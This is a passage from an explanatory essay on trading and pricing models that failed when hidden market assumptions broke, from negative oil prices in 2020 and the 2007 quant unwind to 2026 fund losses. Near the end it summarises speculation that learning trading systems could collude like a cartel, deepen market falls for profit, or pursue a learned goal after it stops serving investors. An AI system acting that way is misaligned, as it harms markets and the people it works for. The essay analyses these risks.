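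Berkovitz's best argument is that the shortage of storage and the collapse in demand were the same on 21 April as on 20 April, yet the contract settled almost 48 dollars higher on 21 April, at 10.01 dollars. He also pointed out that the tanks at Cushing held about 60 million barrels and had capacity for about 76 million. They had generally held more than 60 million from December 2015 to June 2017 without disrupting the contract's settlement. This second argument is weaker, because nobody else can use an empty tank that has already been leased. But the staff had only press reports about leased space, and Berkovitz was right that they could have looked into it.

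He also wanted an analysis of trade-at-settlement orders, in which two traders agree during the day to trade at whatever the settlement price turns out to be, plus or minus up to 10 cents. A trader who has agreed to buy this way gains from a low settlement price, and so has reason to sell other contracts beforehand to push it down. The CFTC had brought two earlier cases over manipulation with such orders. On 20 April, traders exchanged 11,568 contracts at the 10-cent limit, compared with 164 in all of 2019. The staff reported these numbers but did not estimate how the trades affected the price, and said that judging anyone's conduct was outside the scope of their report.

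The cause of the fall affects how to build a better model. If a shortage of storage tanks caused it, a model with available storage as an input might have given some warning. If orders tied to the settlement price caused it, a model of supply and demand would not have helped, because neither changed much between 2:08 and 2:28 p.m. Both explanations could be partly true.

A model builder could have questioned whether prices had to be positive without knowing what would push them below zero. The CFTC staff give two examples of negative energy prices from 2019: natural gas in West Texas in March, when supply exceeded pipeline capacity, and European electricity on a Sunday in May. Because oil is easier to store than electricity, it was reasonable to think negative oil prices unlikely, but not impossible.

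### Option models that need a positive price

Many option models do treat negative prices as impossible. A put option on a futures contract gives its owner the right to sell the contract at a fixed price, called the strike. A call gives the right to buy. In 1976 Fischer Black published a formula for such options that exchanges and traders still use. Leaving out interest, it values a put at

P = K · N(−d₂) − F · N(−d₁)

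with d₁ = [ln(F/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

where F is the futures price, K the strike, T the time to expiry in years, σ the volatility in percentage terms, and N the cumulative normal distribution. The formula follows from the assumption that the logarithm of the price at expiry has a normal distribution, so it allows only positive prices.

If the futures price is negative and the strike is positive, the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. The calculation also fails if either is zero. The problem is worse when both are negative, because their ratio is positive and a program can return a number without an error message. For a price and strike of minus 5 dollars and σ√T of 0.5, the formula values the put at minus 0.99 dollars. An option can't have a negative value, because its owner can decline to exercise it.

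The replacement is much older. In his doctoral thesis of 1900, the French mathematician Louis Bachelier assumed that price changes are normal in dollars instead of percentages. His model values the same put at

P = (K − F) · N(−d) + s√T · n(d), with d = (F − K) / (s√T)

where s is the volatility in dollars and n is the normal density. There is no logarithm, so any price and any strike will do.

Suppose a futures contract trades at 20 dollars and the standard deviation of its price over the option's remaining month, s√T, is 10 dollars. A put with a strike of zero pays out only if the oil price goes negative. For this put, d is 2, N(−2) is 0.0228 and n(2) is 0.0540, so it is worth −20 × 0.0228 + 10 × 0.0540, or about 0.085 dollars a barrel, which is 85 dollars per contract. Under Black's assumption it is worth nothing. At the settlement price of 20 April, it would have paid 37,630 dollars.

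The two models also give different option values when oil prices are positive. In the table below, each put has a strike equal to the futures price. Black's σ√T is 0.5 and Bachelier's s√T is 10 dollars, so the two models give nearly the same value when the futures price is 20 dollars.

| Futures price and strike | Put value, Black | Put value, Bachelier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.95 | 3.99 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 3.99 |
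| 1 | 0.20 | 3.99 |
| −5 | −0.99 | 3.99 |

Black's values shrink because the model assumes that a cheaper barrel moves by fewer dollars. Traders can correct for this by entering a higher volatility when oil is at 5 dollars, but this fails at 1 dollar. A put with a strike of 1 dollar can pay at most 1 dollar if prices stay positive, so no volatility can raise its value to 3.99 dollars. If oil still moves by 10 dollars a month, Black's model therefore becomes unusable while the price is still above zero, even though the program runs without an error.

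Bachelier's model also makes a questionable assumption, that the price of oil moves by as many dollars when a barrel costs 10 dollars as when it costs 100. The model allows negative prices, but it would still have treated the fall on 20 April as extremely unlikely. A standard deviation of 10 dollars over a month of 21 trading days is about 2.20 dollars a day, and the contract fell by 55.36 dollars from the start of trading to settlement, about 25 times as much.

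On 8 April, CME Clearing (2020) published a plan for switching its option models to Bachelier's, which it already used for some other options. CME Clearing guarantees trades on the exchange and collects margin, the deposit that traders put up against losses. It said it might switch if WTI futures for any month settled between 8 and 11 dollars. That range was supposed to give warning, but the May contract went from 18.27 dollars on Friday 17 April to minus 37.63 on Monday without settling in it. The contract first settled in the range on 21 April. CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) announced the change that day, with effect from the end-of-day margin calculation on 22 April.

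The clearing house had seen that prices might not stay positive and had a tested plan, but its trigger was useful only if the price fell slowly enough to settle between 8 and 11 dollars on the way down. It is unclear how much harm the delay caused. The plan probably still saved time, because the clearing house needed only two days to change models after the price went negative.

The change was temporary. CME Clearing's *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020), dated 13 August, restored the old models from 31 August. (Whaley's model is related to Black's but covers options that the owner can exercise before expiry.) The clearing house was again assuming that prices would be positive, but this time it did so knowingly and had a replacement that it had already used.

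### A broker that had been warned

Interactive Brokers, a large US online broker, used trading software that could not handle negative oil prices, and it had no replacement ready. Programmers had written the software by hand, so the assumption that prices would not go negative was not learned from past data. The case is still useful because the firm knew about the assumption before prices fell below zero.

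The CFTC (2021) found that the firm was "on notice" that oil prices could go negative but did not adequately prepare its system. Customers could not see negative prices or enter orders at them, and the system failed to enforce the minimum margin for one type of WTI contract. According to the CFTC order, these failures affected hundreds of accounts, and customers who had bet on rising prices lost more than $82.57 million by the firm's estimate at the time. The firm had to pay that amount in restitution, which its earlier payments to customers covered, and a $1.75 million penalty.

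Bloomberg News' *Oil crash busted a broker's computers and inflicted huge losses* (2020) follows Syed Shah, a customer who started the day with $77,000 in his account. He bought 26 contracts as the price fell from $3.30 to 50 cents. He then tried to place an order at a negative price, and the system rejected it, which made him more confident that oil couldn't go below zero. At 2:11 p.m. he bought another 212 contracts at what his screen showed as one cent, when the market was at about -$3.70. The contracts settled at -$37.63, and his 238 contracts left him owing about $9 million.

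The margin error did more damage than the missing minus sign. Interactive Brokers asked Shah for 30 dollars of margin per contract, while the exchange where similar contracts traded would have required 6,930. At the exchange's rate, his 77,000 dollars would have covered 11 contracts, and he would have lost about 414,000 dollars, more than five times what he had but less than a twentieth of what he owed. Shah thought that the software had treated the price as the most a buyer could lose. That roughly fits the 30-dollar margin, since 1,000 barrels at one cent cost 10 dollars. If so, the margin requirement was lowest when the possible loss was greatest relative to it.

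Thomas Peterffy, the firm's founder and chairman, accepted the blame but argued that the warning had come too late. The exchange had invited firms to test their systems with negative prices five days before the crash. Peterffy said that five days, including a weekend, was not enough to change a complex system during a pandemic. That may have been too little time for the reprogramming, but according to CFTC staff, public notices about negative prices began on 3 April, 17 days before the crash. The firm could also have stopped customers from opening new positions as the price approached zero, which would presumably have taken less work than making the whole system accept negative numbers.

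Peterffy added that customers might not have been able to sell anyway, because so few people were trading. That may be true of customers who already held contracts. But for someone like Shah, who bought most of his contracts after the price had gone negative, seeing the real price would probably have been enough to stop him from buying them.

### Oil prices after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

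In 2026 the price broke out of its range in the other direction. The US and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, nearly stopped. Brent, the main international benchmark, had traded at 70 dollars on 27 February. It later rose above 105 dollars, according to *What futures and options say about the cost of war*. The price of physical cargoes rose further. *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), a commentary from the International Energy Agency, reports that the North Sea Dated benchmark for these cargoes reached a record 144 dollars in early April.

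Oil prices fell below 70 dollars a barrel in June after an agreement between the US and Iran, according to Argus Media's *Strait talk* (2026). Attacks on ships resumed on 7 July. By 24 July the strait was largely blocked again, and Nguyen (2026) reported in *Pressure on the oil market is mounting* that Brent had risen by 30 dollars to 100. Physical Brent rose from 89.64 dollars on 28 August to 114.26 dollars on 9 September, according to S&P Global's *Platts Dated Brent rallies to $114.26/b as US-Iran war heats up* (2026).

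Before the war, the US Energy Information Administration expected Brent to average 56 dollars in 2026, and in February the IEA expected supply to exceed demand by 3.7 million barrels a day that year. Then flows through the strait fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million between March and May. That drop of 17.3 million was nearly five times the expected surplus, although pipelines, other suppliers and emergency stocks replaced part of the lost supply. The IEA also changed its forecast for 2026 demand from growth of 850,000 barrels a day to a fall of 1.1 million.

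These forecasts depended on an open strait, as the earlier power-price model depended on cheap gas. But energy analysts had worried about a closure for decades, so this assumption was hardly unstated. Even so, a single forecast of 56 dollars can't show the risk of a closure. A forecaster who gave a closure a 5% chance, and expected oil at 120 dollars if it happened, would have raised the average forecast by only about 3 dollars, to 59, which would have been little help to anyone who needed to prepare for 120.

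### What trend followers assume

A trend follower is a fund or program that buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling. Many of these funds are commodity trading advisers, or CTAs, and most leave the decisions to computer models. Unlike Black's formula, a trend-following rule can work at any price. It depends on the assumption that price moves last long enough for a trader who joins late to profit.

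Suppose a trader holds one barrel after a day on which the price rose, and is short one barrel after a day on which it fell. If the price goes from 70 to 72, 74, 76 and 78 dollars, the trader buys at 72 and gains 6 dollars. If it goes from 70 to 72, back to 70, to 72 and to 70 again, the trader loses 2 dollars on each of three days, or 6 dollars in total. The price moves by 2 dollars a day in both cases, so a risk model that uses only the size of daily moves gives the same result for both. If each move is m dollars and the next one goes in the same direction with probability p, the expected gain is (2p − 1) · m dollars a day. With moves of 2 dollars, a fall in p from 0.55 to 0.45 turns an average gain of 20 cents a day into a loss of 20 cents. The fall in p is concept drift, because the same rise in the price now predicts a different next move.

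Actual trend followers look back over weeks or months and combine several signals, so a two-day reversal hurts them less, but longer reversals still hurt them. Rigzone's *Iran Risk Hands Oil Algos Early Test* reports, citing figures from the analytics firm Kpler, that these traders lost money in oil in 2025 for the third year in a row, their longest losing streak in data going back to 2000. In 2025 they changed their position in US oil in about 80% of weeks, as news about tariffs and wars pushed prices up and down. Cayler Capital, an oil trading firm, described "signals that worked for about two days before reversing".

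Trend followers did make money in the last quarter of 2025, when most traders came to agree that there was too much oil and prices moved more steadily. Some computer-driven strategies also profited during the year from contracts for later delivery and from price differences between delivery dates for refined products. A model that failed on the nearest crude oil contract could therefore have worked on other contracts in the same market.

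### Trend followers' results in 2026

In January, trend followers switched from betting on falling oil prices to betting on rising ones, according to Kpler's figures. WTI gained nearly 7% in one week, then reversed sharply the following Monday. When Rigzone published its report, trend followers' returns for the month were slightly negative.

Results were better in February. Hedgeweek's *Oil and the Strait of Hormuz* reports that an index of commodity hedge funds rose by 4.1% that month, and attributes the gain to trend followers who had positioned themselves before the conflict. The strikes began on Saturday 28 February, so the gain came before markets could react to them. The index also covers commodity funds in general, including those that don't follow trends or don't trade much oil. The gain is decent evidence that trend followers held the right positions when the war began, but it doesn't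 show what they earned afterwards.

Information for the following months is better on positions than on profits. On 17 April, Brent fell by more than 10 dollars as traders hoped that the strait would reopen. Kpler (2026) estimated that trend followers sold about 53,500 lots of 1,000 barrels. Their position went from 82% to 27% long within an hour. Each dollar the price fell before they sold cost them 53.5 million dollars on those lots.

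Whether the funds lost money overall depends on when they bought. Kpler expected further selling if Brent dropped to 82.96 dollars, so the price was still above that level. Ignoring the cost of moving from one contract to the next, a fund that bought at 70 dollars before the war would have been at least about 13 dollars a barrel ahead, while one that bought near the peak would have lost heavily. The later swings, from below 70 dollars in June to 100 in July, could have produced a gain or a loss, depending on how quickly a fund's model reacted.

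Past returns give some reason to expect gains. Hedgeweek cites research by the data firm PivotalPath, which found that managed futures funds, most of which follow trends, returned 9.1% on average in periods when crude traded between $100 and $140. But this average is weak evidence about oil trading in 2026, because the funds also trade shares, bonds and currencies, and there have been few such periods.

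### Losses by models and losses by people

Some of the largest reported changes in fund value had little to do with trading models. Pierre Andurand's Commodities Discretionary Enhanced fund, where people choose the positions, gained 6% in one week early in the war. It had fallen by as much as 60% in 2025. Trend followers also lost money in oil that year, so the market was hard for experienced people as well as for models. The models' losses alone don't show that people would have done better.

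For most other funds, the reports do not show how much of the result came from models and how much from human judgement. RCMA Capital gained 9.5% over the five days to 6 March. Over roughly the same period, Millennium Management lost about $1.5 billion, Balyasny lost 3.5% and Citadel's main fund lost about 2%, while D. E. Shaw's Composite fund gained 0.3%. Millennium, Balyasny and Citadel each run many teams, some of which rely on models and some on judgement. Hedgeweek reports that part of Citadel's loss came from its macro trading unit, but not how that unit made its decisions or how much of each fund's result came from oil.

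Data on positions also don't separate computer-driven funds from people. Gulf Times' *Hedge funds turn most bullish on oil since 2020 amid Iran war* reports that money managers increased their net bet on rising Brent prices to 351,032 lots in the week to 10 March, the highest since February 2020. The exchange counts both groups as money managers.

*Shifting Oil Market Positioning During the Strait of Hormuz Crisis*, a study by the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, tries to separate trend followers from discretionary traders, who make each trading decision themselves. According to Trend's news report on the study, *Oxford Institute highlights changing oil market positions amid Hormuz crisis*, trend followers were active mainly in Brent. Discretionary traders also started mainly in Brent, but they held most of the positions in WTI and refined products. A large loss on diesel in the summer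 was therefore more likely to be a discretionary trader's than a trend follower's. Both groups traded Brent, so knowing that a loss occurred there does little to identify which group took it.

Even if the funds could be cleanly divided, some decisions would fall between the categories. The institute found that speculators cut their positions partly because of tighter value-at-risk limits, so a trader who wanted to keep a position may have had to sell it because of a risk model.

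## Trading models that assumed other traders would behave as before

A backtest assumes that past prices would have been the same no matter how many other people used the trading rule. But a fund that needs to sell gets a good price only if somebody else wants to buy, and a bad one if other funds with the same shares are selling too. Price records seldom show how many such funds there are, so a model fitted to those records depends on that number staying about the same and on the other holders not all selling at once. Traders call a position crowded when so many of them hold it that one seller's trades cause losses to the others.

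### How one fund's sale spreads

Suppose ten funds each have $100 million of capital and use borrowed money to hold $400 million of the same shares. Their leverage (the value of their positions divided by their capital) is 4, the most their lenders allow. Every $100 million of selling lowers the price of the shares by 0.5%. One fund then sells everything because it has lost money on mortgages, which have nothing to do with these shares.

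The fund's sale lowers the price by 2%. Each of the other nine funds loses $8 million, which leaves it with $92 million of capital and $392 million of shares. At a leverage of 4 it may hold only $368 million, so it has to sell $24 million. Together the nine funds sell $216 million, which lowers the price again and forces them to sell more.

| Round | Total sold, $ million | Fall in price | Capital left in each of the nine funds, $ million |
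|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.0% | 92.0 |
| 2 | 216 | 1.1% | 88.0 |
| 3 | 107 | 0.5% | 86.1 |
| 4 | 51 | 0.3% | 85.3 |
| All rounds | about 820 | 4.0% | 84.5 |

The nine funds lose over 15% of their capital, although nothing has happened to the companies whose shares they own. While the falls are small, each round is roughly

n · L(L − 1) · C · k

times as large as the one before, where n is the number of remaining funds, L their leverage, C the capital of each, and k the fall in price per dollar sold. Here that comes to 0.54. With three other funds instead of nine, the price would fall by only 2.4% in total. With twenty, it would fall by about 16%, and the funds would lose about half their capital. Leverage has an even stronger effect than the number of funds. If the nine funds had a leverage and a limit of 2, the same initial fall of 2% would cost them 4.4% of their capital. A backtest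 on data from years with three such funds would show none of this.

Funds can end up with the same positions without copying each other. They fit their models to the same price history, find the same patterns in it, and often use the same commercial software to control risk.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most successful US hedge funds had record losses. Nearly all were quant funds, which choose investments with computer models. Most were also market-neutral, meaning they bet on some shares and against others in equal amounts, so that a rise or fall in the whole market should make little difference. Because funds keep their trades secret, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this kind to see what it would have earned.

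Their strategy is contrarian. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The position in share i is

w = −(R_i − R_m) / N

where R_i is the share's return on the previous day, R_m the average return of all shares, and N the number of shares. The strategy makes money if yesterday's losers recover, as they often do when somebody was in a hurry to sell and accepted a low price. It loses money if the same shares keep falling, for example because a large fund needs several days to sell everything. Khandani and Lo therefore used it to detect large liquidations.

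The strategy's average return before trading costs fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund would have needed leverage of nearly 8 to 1 in 2006, counting long and short positions together, to earn what leverage of 2 to 1 had earned in 1998. They therefore simulated August 2007 at both levels.

| Date | Return at a leverage of 2 | Return at a leverage of 8 |
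|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. Over the whole week, however, Khandani and Lo's daily returns for the strategy sum to a loss of only 1.72% at the higher leverage. A fund that reset its leverage to 8 every day would have lost about 5.5%, because the earlier losses had reduced its capital before Friday's gain. A fund that closed its positions on Thursday evening would have lost about 24%.

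Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that at least one large market-neutral fund or trading desk suddenly sold its portfolio, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. In their account, the price changes hurt funds with similar positions, and those funds then reduced their own positions, which caused the losses on Thursday.

The rebound is probably the best evidence for this. If investors had learned something bad about the companies, prices should not have recovered. The US stock market also rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so funds that simply own shares were probably not selling. The strategy's losses were largest in several groups of mid-sized companies. Quant funds were likely to be most active there, because shares in the smallest companies are hard to trade in bulk and those in the largest offered the strategy little profit. The same strategy showed no unusual losses in August 1998, when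 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was collapsing and other funds were selling bonds in a hurry. Less money was invested in such share-trading strategies then.

A year later, Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, added evidence from about 805 million individual trades. They simulated portfolios based on five common ways of picking shares, such as buying companies that are cheap relative to their accounting value. The results suggest that the selling began in July and continued until the end of the year. Khandani and Lo also simulated market-making, which means buying from impatient sellers and selling to impatient buyers. The simulated strategy lost money in the week of 6 August but made money before and after. They infer that market-makers traded less from 8 August, so there were fewer buyers just as more funds needed to sell.

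All of this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo had no records of any fund's positions, trades or borrowing. Their leverage figure of 8 is an estimate of what a fund would have needed to keep up its returns, and funds may have used a different amount. They can't say who sold first, or whether a lender forced the sale or a manager chose to reduce risk. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew the answer, but by 2008 they thought even those people may not have understood what was happening around them.

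### China in February 2024 and July 2026

Chinese quant funds went through a similar episode in early 2024, this time with heavy government intervention. Many of these funds promise to beat a share index. According to Bloomberg's *Quant Models Went Haywire As Chinese Stocks Crashed And Rallied*, they had quietly added shares of small companies that weren't in the index, because small companies had been doing better than large ones. When small companies' shares fell, funds that held many of them began to sell, and some of their investors withdrew money.

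The fall then triggered losses on "snowballs", derivatives that pay interest unless an index drops below a set level. Brokers responded by selling index futures, which lowered futures prices. This made hedging more expensive for market-neutral funds, which hold shares and short index futures as a hedge. Some of these funds had leverage of up to 300%, and they sold shares to close their positions, pushing small companies' share prices down further.

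State-led funds then bought exchange-traded funds that track the main indices. Regulators restricted short selling, which raised the prices of shares that some quant funds had bet against, and limited selling by some leveraged products. In the week to 8 February the CSI 500 index rose by almost 13%, but only 11% of mainland shares did better. High-Flyer, a large quant firm, often held more than 2,000 different shares in one product, so it was almost bound to fall behind the index. Over two weeks, the leading quant funds that tracked the CSI 500 trailed it by 12 percentage points on average.

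Mingxi Capital, one of these firms, said its models "switched from doing it right to getting it wrong repeatedly". The models had relied on other funds not all selling small companies at once and on the state not deciding which shares would recover, and both assumptions failed. Better data on crowding would have helped with the first problem but hardly with the second. Most of this account comes from letters to investors by the managers, who had an obvious reason to blame outside forces, but Bloomberg found that the letters largely agreed with each other.

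The losses of July 2026 look more dramatic but are weaker evidence about the models. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder's fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026) reports that a High-Flyer fund lost 15.7% in the week to 17 July. The fund aims to beat the CSI 1000 index of smaller companies, which fell by more than 12% that week. The market's fall therefore accounts for at least three-quarters of the loss. The model accounts for the remainder, less than 4 percentage points, and the fund had beaten its index by 24 points a year for almost eight years.

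Quant models combine several factors, which are characteristics that have predicted returns, such as a recent rise in price. HanTak, a smaller firm whose similar fund lost about 16.1%, told investors that factors which used to offset one another had all fallen together.

This matters because a fund measures its risk on the assumption that the offsetting will continue. If a fund divides its money equally among n factors, each with standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the whole is

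σ · √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

If three factors each move by 1% a day and have a correlation of −0.3, the portfolio moves by about 0.37% a day. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the portfolio moves by 0.93%, even though no factor has become more volatile. HanTak also reported that market volatility was about 50% higher than in 2025. If each factor's volatility rose by as much, the portfolio would move by 1.4% a day, almost four times what the fund had planned for. HanTak didn't publish its correlations, so these numbers are only illustrative. Either crowding or a market-wide fall in technology shares could explain why the correlations rose. Crowding could raise them because funds that sell everything they own push all their factors down at once.

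### Quant funds outside China in summer 2026

Losses in China did not mean that quant funds were failing everywhere, though they had lost money shortly before. Goldman Sachs estimated that their average gain for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% about two weeks later, mainly because of bets against crowded shares that kept rising (CNA, 2026). Funds run by stockpickers lost 2.2% in the same period, so the quant funds did only somewhat worse.

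In July, however, several large quant funds made money. News Anyway (2026) gives these results:

| Fund | July 2026 | 2026 to the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Institutional Equities | +9.2% | +4.5% |
| Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha | +4.1% | +14% |
| Capital Fund Management, Stratus | +1.9% | +5.4% |
| Graham Capital, Tactical Trend | +1.8% | +23.7% |
| Two Sigma, Absolute Return Enhanced | +0.6% | +9% |
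| Qube, Torus | −0.7% | about +18% |

The figures come from unnamed people close to the firms, and results from well-known funds are weak evidence about the average fund. If the figures are roughly right, the same month was bad for models that had to own small Chinese shares and good for many others. The first Renaissance fund had lost money over the previous six months, so even that fund would have looked like a failed model in June.

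### October and November 2026

Losses were more widespread in the autumn, when technology shares fell sharply. JPMorgan estimated that hedge funds lost 3% in October, according to The Business Times' *Tech sell-off wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting layoffs and risk cuts* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* cites a Bloomberg index that fell 1.7%. Both figures cover all kinds of hedge funds, and few of the funds named in the news were systematic funds, which leave most decisions to models. The results below for individual firms come from The Business Times, cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026) and Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026).

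| Firm | Who decides | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Millennium | Many teams, some systematic | −2.3% |
| ExodusPoint | Many teams | −2.4% |
| Balyasny | Many teams, some systematic | −3.4% |
| Walleye | Many teams | Worst month since March 2020 |
| Lone Pine | Stockpickers | −8.8% |
| Engineers Gate | Systematic | No figure; dismissed most of one team |

Even Engineers Gate is an imperfect example, because the team it dismissed combined models with human analysis of companies. The firm also said the results over 18 months had been too weak, so the events of October may have had little to do with the dismissal.

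On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index fell by 6.4%. Goldman estimated that funds betting both on and against technology shares lost more than 4% that day and that multi-team funds lost 1.4%, but there was no separate estimate for systematic funds. Later that month, Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reported that systematic strategies were struggling as sharp swings in share prices led to further selling. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* put the loss for all hedge funds at over 3% in the week to 20 November.

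These months do show how risk rules force people to sell. Many multi-team funds make a manager start selling after a loss of 5%, and may close the team after 7.5%, Hindustan Times reports. Such a rule protects a fund if other funds aren't applying it to the same shares. The research firm PivotalPath found a high and growing overlap among the ten largest multi-team funds, so they are likely to sell many of the same things when prices fall. Stockpickers who like the same companies and work under the same loss limits can produce the same spiral without a trained model.

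The effect of this selling on the market is less clear. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade* describes heavy selling in the first week of November, which Goldman thought had contributed to the turmoil. Hindustan Times disagrees, citing UBS data. Funds had sold more on each of six days in the previous month than on 5 November, when they had little left to sell. Each bank mostly sees its own clients' trades, which may explain some of the disagreement.

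### Bad forecasts or too much borrowing

The funds' losses in 2007 came from failed forecasts as well as too much borrowing. The contrarian strategy's forecast that yesterday's losers would recover was wrong for three days and then right again. Khandani and Lo illustrate how other funds' trades can cause such losses, using an arbitrary strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and bets against those with even ones. If enough large funds held this portfolio and one of them had to sell quickly, the others would lose money regardless of the strategy's merits.

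But leverage can't be the whole explanation. At a leverage of 2, a fund that closed its positions on Thursday evening would have lost about 6% in the week. At the strategy's average return in 2007, it would need about 50 trading days to earn that back. At a leverage of 8, the loss would be about 24%, but the daily gains would be four times as large, so recovery would again take about 50 days. Borrowing more leaves the ratio of losses to ordinary gains almost unchanged, but it affects whether the fund can hold its positions until Friday, because a lender may tolerate a 6% loss but not a 24% one.

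The funds set their leverage partly with risk models, which failed to generalise even though the forecasts of returns held up reasonably well. David Viniar, then Goldman's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such day is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so the estimated standard deviation was probably wrong. The funds had measured it in years when fewer of them held these positions and none had been forced to sell on this scale. Khandani and Lo add that market-neutral funds had helped to keep prices calm by buying what others were dumping. Because prices were calm, their models estimated that risk was low, which seemed to justify more borrowing.

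Failure of generalisation and leverage contributed in different proportions in the other cases. The Chinese funds that tracked an index in 2024 fell behind it even where they had not borrowed, because they had bet on small companies. That was mostly a failure of generalisation, which the leveraged funds made worse. At the other extreme, Situational Awareness, a technology fund but not a quant fund, lost 67% in July 2026 as semiconductor shares fell, with leverage that reportedly reached 400%, according to News Anyway. Borrowing to invest in a few popular shares was enough to cause that loss.

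### Predictions that change what they predict

Crowding is an example of a wider problem that Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt called performative prediction in 2020, in which using a model changes the outcomes it predicts. For example, a forecast that a share will rise leads people to buy it now, so the price rises immediately instead of later. The problem resembles the Lucas critique, except that people respond to the model instead of a government's policy.

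In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction they come from D(θ), which depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. The quantity to minimise is then

E over Z drawn from D(θ) of ℓ(Z; θ)

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of error, on a case Z. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so that fitting it again would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting reaches a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model.

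A small example shows why the strength of investors' response matters. Suppose a trading signal earns 10% a year when nobody uses it. Investors use last year's return as their forecast, f, and each percentage point of forecast return attracts enough money to lower the actual return by s points. The actual return is then 10 − s · f, and investors stay away if f is negative.

| Year | Return if s = 0.5 | Return if s = 1.2 |
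|---|---|---|
| 0, signal unused | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | −2% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.25% | −2% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 10% |

The forecasts settle at about 6.7% with the weaker response but never settle with the stronger one. In the stronger case, each year's forecast fits the previous year exactly but is badly wrong for the current one, and refitting every year keeps the cycle going. An analyst who saw only the returns would report a regime change every year, and would need to know how much money was following the signal to find the single, constant relation.

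Khandani and Lo describe a similar cycle in which money crowds into a strategy, returns fall, money leaves and returns recover. The decline in their contrarian strategy's return fits the first half of this cycle, since funds of this type grew to over $160 billion by early 2007. But trading technology, market rules and volatility also changed over those years, so the decline doesn't show how much crowding contributed.

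### Trading systems that learn

The funds of 2007 mostly used fairly simple rules that people had chosen. Some economists expect worse crowding from systems that learn their own rules. Hall, who sat on the Bank of England committee responsible for financial stability, imagined two such systems in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). He stressed that he was describing a possible future, not something he saw in markets at the time.

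He calls one of them Val, a neural network that estimates what assets are worth and trades when its estimates differ from their prices. If Val does better than human traders, investors move their money to it and the humans leave. Once firms agree on the best way to build such a network, they have little reason to pay for a different one. As more money goes into the same trades, the profit on each one shrinks and firms borrow more to make up for it. The market is then efficient in normal times, but no traders remain who would react differently to a surprise.

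Much of this already happened without neural networks. Hall compares it with LTCM, whose value-at-risk model left out the volatile markets of 1987, and the falling returns and rising leverage estimated by Khandani and Lo follow the same pattern. Hall's new claim is that learning systems will become more alike than people are. Hall calls this an intuition and concedes that networks with different data and time horizons might be as diverse as human traders.

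Flo, the other network, predicts what other traders will do. If it earned most when markets were unstable, it might learn to make a fall worse. This would go beyond a tacit assumption, since Flo would profit from the change in conditions that ruins Val. The support for this comes from simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, which Hall cites. Artificial traders learned to earn nearly as much as a cartel without being told to cooperate, and the simulated market became less liquid. This is evidence that learning systems can find such strategies in a simple market, but not that they would do so in a real one with many more participants. Hall also mentions a Dutch survey in which trading firms said they mainly used linear and logistic regression.

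Brunnermeier (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a draft for the annual central bankers' meeting at Jackson Hole, and acknowledges that the paper is speculative. One of its examples is similar to the gas-price model. A system that learns to trade during decades of falling interest rates, when holding long-term bonds was nearly always profitable, may learn to hold them as a goal in itself. When rates rise, it keeps pursuing that goal skilfully, although doing so now loses money.

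Positions alone can't show whether a firm's model has a bad forecast or has learned a preference for long-term bonds, because it would hold the same bonds in either case. Once new data correct the forecast, a system that had wrongly predicted falling rates should sell, while one with the learned preference would keep the bonds even as it correctly predicted a loss. Brunnermeier gives no example of a real trading system that did this.

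Brunnermeier's main argument is that human traders will hesitate to buy in a falling market if the sellers are systems that nobody can interpret. Traders need some idea of why prices are falling before they buy, and here they can't tell a forced sale from bad news. While they wait, prices fall further. Simulations give mixed evidence on whether such systems would also act together. Brunnermeier cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms coordinated more than large language models, which behaved in varied and unpredictable ways.

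There is some evidence from real markets that buyers retreat. In August 2007, market-makers seem to have pulled back on the second day of losses, when they could not know who was selling or why. But those sellers were funds run by people, and other buyers returned within two days. Nobody has tested whether buyers would take longer to return if the sellers were learning systems.

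## Finding the assumptions before a model is deployed

A test on held-back days can't reveal a condition that held on all of them. To find one, the builder has to look outside the training data, at longer records and at what people know about the market. Five checks do this, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. List the inputs and outside causes that barely moved in training.
2. Shift each one and record the change in the forecast and in the position.
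3. Test the model on whole regimes that it has not seen.
4. Train several versions that score equally well and compare them under stress.
5. Start from an unacceptable loss and look for conditions that would produce it.

### Listing what barely moved

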